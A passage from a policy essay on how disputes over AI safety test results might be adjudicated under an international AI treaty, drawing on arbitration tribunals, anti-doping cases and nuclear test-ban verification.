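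Iran and the United States chose a different arrangement in 1981, when they set up a claims tribunal in The Hague after the hostage crisis. Each government appoints three of the tribunal's nine members, and the other three come from third countries. In 1984 two Iranian members physically attacked a Swedish colleague. The tribunal survived and has settled thousands of claims, so adjudication is possible even between governments without diplomatic relations. But a similar tribunal for AI disputes would reveal the probes to members from the tested state.

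State B would still need someone to argue its case. In some British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate reads the secret evidence and argues on behalf of the person it concerns. After reading it, the advocate generally may not discuss the case with that person without permission. State B could choose an advocate from a third country and explain its concerns before the advocate read the disputed probes. Afterwards, the advocate could not ask State B's engineers about an unexpected technical detail without risking a leak, so the defence would be weaker than one from an ordinary lawyer.

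The adjudicators would compare the probe with the treaty, check whether a careful model could have passed, and look at how other models did. Evidence of an author effect could help them decide where to look, but it could not establish whether a particular probe was unfair. The panel that wrote the probe should also have a chance to defend it. When an athlete challenges the scientific validity of a testing method, the 2027 Code requires that WADA be notified and gives it ten days from receiving the case file to join the proceedings.

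Judges may also reject a finding that is probably true because the test behind it is too unreliable. In 2013 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared the Estonian skier Andrus Veerpalu of using growth hormone because the skiing federation had not shown that the limit separating positive from negative results was statistically reliable. The judges still thought many factors suggested he had doped. A finding based on an AI test panel could be rejected for the same reason if the pass mark was set without enough pilot data.

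If the adjudicators find a probe unfair, the custodian should remove it from the score and rescore every other model tested on it. State B will challenge only probes that its model failed, which can distort the result. Suppose the model failed 20 of 100 probes, and that a tenth of the failed probes and a tenth of the passed ones are faulty. Removing only the two faulty failures would lower the failure rate to 18 in 98, or 18.4 per cent. Removing the eight faulty passes as well would leave it at 18 in 90, or 20 per cent. The adjudicators should therefore also review a random sample of the probes the model passed, and correct the score for the share they find faulty.

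The adjudicators would have to work fast. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and was already making claims about its successor in October. If a dispute lasted three months, the developer might have replaced the model by the time it was settled. Members would not restrict trade over a provisional result, so a state with a bad result would gain from delay. Sports bodies limit this incentive by suspending some athletes before their hearings. An AI treaty could allow temporary restrictions for the worst hazards, such as help with biological weapons, and require the adjudicators to hear those cases first.

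Neither the United States nor China is likely to give judges broad powers. The United States rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling for Nicaragua, and China rejected the 2016 arbitration ruling on the South China Sea. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, states can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only by mutual consent. The United States and China might more easily accept adjudicators who can rule on whether an AI test was valid but not on whether a state has broken the AI treaty.

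### Who draws the conclusion

The test-ban organisation goes further in separating measurement from judgement. Its data centre collects signals from a worldwide network that includes 50 primary earthquake-monitoring stations. It publishes the location of each event with its uncertainty, and filters out events that look natural or non-nuclear. But the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the member states. Any state can obtain the raw data and have the centre filter the results by the state's own criteria.

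States had practical reasons to keep this power. Some have satellites and spies whose evidence they won't share with an international body, and few governments would let technical staff in Vienna accuse them of breaking a treaty. The arrangement also protects the staff, because a government that dislikes a conclusion has to argue with the states that drew it. It can attack the data only by pointing to an error that others can check.

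After an inspection, the accused state has 48 hours to comment on the draft report, and the Director-General must attach the state's comments. Inspectors who disagree with each other may also attach their observations. The council of states then considers whether anyone broke the treaty and whether the inspection request was an abuse.

An AI custodian could likewise report that a model failed 10 per cent of the probes, give the margin of error, and let the council decide whether this was a breach. The council would be freer to excuse a friend or condemn a rival, but everyone could compare its decision with the published figure.

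Governments could not check an AI test result for themselves as they can check earthquake data. A government that doubts the data centre's account of an event can ask its own seismologists to analyse the signals, but the custodian of an AI test has to keep the equivalent material, the probes and the model's responses, secret. A failure rate also already contains a judgement about what counts as unsafe. Governments would therefore need the adjudicators to rule that the test was valid before they drew any conclusion from the figure.
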